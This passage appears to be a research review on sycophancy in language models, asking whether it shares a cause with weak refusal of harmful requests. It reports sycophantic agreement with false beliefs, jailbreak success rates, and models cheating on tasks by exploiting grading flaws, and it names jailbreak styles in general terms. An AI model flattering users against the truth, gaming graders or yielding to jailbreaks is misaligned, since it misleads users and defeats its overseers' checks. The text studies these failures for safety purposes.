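Another limitation is that the experiment made models sycophantic and then showed that injection limits the damage, rather than starting with an ordinary chatbot and making it less sycophantic. With injection, the 9B and 35B models refused no more often than they had before any fine-tuning, whether requests were plain or came with pressure. So the results support a connection between learned sycophancy and refusal under pressure, but they don't show that reducing a finished chatbot's sycophancy would make it safer.

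A connection that appears only under pressure fits both the weaker version of the single-tendency hypothesis and a common late stage.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made models more sycophantic without training them on sycophantic answers. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

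On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model comforts them and agrees.

The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference toward the model. Praise therefore did not worsen the weakness that warmth training had created.

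Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Wang and colleagues lacked, fine-tuning three of the models on cold, blunt rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes.

The warm models were more sycophantic than the original models but refused harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset at similar rates. This may not show that the two behaviors are separate, because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in the training data so that the models would not unlearn them. Refusals were one of six equally sampled types of conversation, so about a sixth of the training conversations showed the model how to refuse warmly. Warmth training without those examples might have had a different result.

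The refusal test also leaves out social pressure, the condition in which Wang and colleagues found the largest losses. A warm model might refuse a stranger's blunt request but help a sad user who says they trust it. Ibrahim and colleagues already had sentences expressing sadness and closeness, so they could have added them to the harmful requests to test this.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

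Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied consistency training to both sycophancy and jailbreaks. This method trains a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. The cue might be a user's preference for a wrong answer or the text of a jailbreak.

They compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training records the model's own answer to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training leaves the answer alone and tries to make the model process both prompts in the same way before it replies. It minimizes

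loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at their ends.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could help by copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it ran. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. A user's opinion therefore seems to affect the answer through several layers, so correcting one layer may miss part of the opinion's influence.

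The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. "Outputs" means the method that trains on answers, and "activations" means the method that trains on internal processing.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer: before | Activations | Outputs | Jailbreak success: before | Activations | Outputs |
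|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% | 54% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% | 71% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 72% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 56% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% | 68% | 52% | 3% |

Part of the improvement against jailbreaks came from greater caution. After training on outputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73% of one set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98%. With the activation method it still answered 95%, but many more jailbreaks succeeded than after training on outputs.

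The gap between the two methods on jailbreaks has a technical explanation, which makes it weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. The activation method compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, so it has very little to compare if a jailbreak adds its text there.

The output and activation methods reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B by about the same amount, but the output method moved the model's activations on the clean and altered prompts further apart, while the activation method brought them closer together. Since two quite different internal changes can correct the same failure, one method's success against two failures is weak evidence that they share a cause.

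To test for a shared cause, researchers would have to train a model against sycophancy and then measure its resistance to jailbreaks, or the reverse. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for the two problems and report no such test. Without further training, they could run the jailbreak test on the models they trained against sycophancy. Their jailbreaks used role-play, strange strings of text and long lists that hide a harmful request, so even a positive result would need repeating with persuasion techniques.

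### When consistency makes things worse

Consistency training depends on good answers to the clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on math conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. When Africa and Mani applied consistency training to these models, the activation method raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points and the output method by 10.0. They explain that such models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts as well, so training made the fault more consistent.

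Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute, also measured harmful compliance across models with four different faults and several kinds of consistency training. On a scale where 0 means no harmful help, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Yet training usually reduced two of the four faults, including cheating on tasks by exploiting flaws in their grading. Harmful compliance therefore rose in many runs where the original fault became less common.

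This is probably because almost any further fine-tuning of these models weakened refusal somewhat. Wang and colleagues' 9B and 35B models also refused plain requests less often after training on sycophantic answers. Without a version fine-tuned on independent answers, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from sycophancy.

### Where sycophancy enters training

If sycophancy and weak refusals have a common origin, they might appear at the same point in a model's training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations. Next, they usually train it on preferences, using pairs of better and worse replies. Some finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

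The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human preferences, and OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal version of this explanation, in which people's comparisons of responses bias the reward model toward agreement and training against that model amplifies the bias.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* checks this in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released the model from each training stage. It measures sycophancy with three tests. The table gives the average score across the three families, where a higher score means more sycophancy.

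| Test | Base model | After example conversations | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after a rebuttal | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase late in training was 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, and it came from the final reinforcement learning stage, after preference training.

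Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because many of the example conversations were written by other models that had been through preference training. The preferred replies also scored higher than the rejected ones along a sycophancy direction in all three families, so preference training does push toward sycophancy, even if the example conversations had already produced most of it.

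In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that their measure of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whereas the three tests above had found increases of only 2 to 4 points in the same model at the same stage. When they retrained Tülu 3 on the kind of preference data used for OLMo 3, the retrained model was significantly more sycophantic than the original.

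### Following a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such disagreements arise because studies measure two behaviors with different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They also separated how strongly a claim affects a model from how firmly the model held its answer:

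lead = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead over it. Suppose a base model has a lead of 2, its finished version has a lead of 6, and a user's claim pushes both by 3. The base model switches and the finished one does not, although the claim affected them equally. Counting changed answers would make the finished model look less sycophantic when it was only more confident.

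Base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. After later training, models still ranked two kinds of claim in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 comparisons.

The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer, saying only that it seemed wrong and asking whether the model was sure. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with assistant training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, including versions trained only on example conversations. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give way less often and OLMo 2 more often.

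Naming an alternative made the objection much more effective. When the user said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the trained models switched to that option in 12% to 52% of cases if the sentence came with the question, and in 61% to 100% if it came after the model's answer. In several models, being confident in an answer barely reduced switching. OLMo 2 gave up all the answers it was most confident in, but the finished Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its own, so assistant training doesn't have to produce this weakness to the same degree.

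These findings seem to conflict with the rebuttal test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where base models gave way most. The rebuttals in that test escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, so they contained claims as well as disapproval. Yao and colleagues would expect base models to respond to the claims. Yao and colleagues measured only which letter a model chose in conversations of at most two turns, so their results may not carry over to longer advice.

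If the distinction does carry over, the false psychiatrist and the irritated patient exploit weaknesses that models acquire at different stages of training. The psychiatrist cites an invented guideline, and models learn from ordinary text to give weight to claims from apparent experts. The patient only expresses displeasure, and models seem to become vulnerable to that when developers turn them into assistants. Better example conversations might therefore make models less likely to give in to the patient but do little about the psychiatrist.

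None of these studies of training stages measured refusal of harmful requests. The intermediate versions are public, so researchers could test persuasion attacks and repeated insistence on each one, starting after the training on example conversations, once the model has learned to refuse. If both kinds of pressure became more effective at the same stages across several model families, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.
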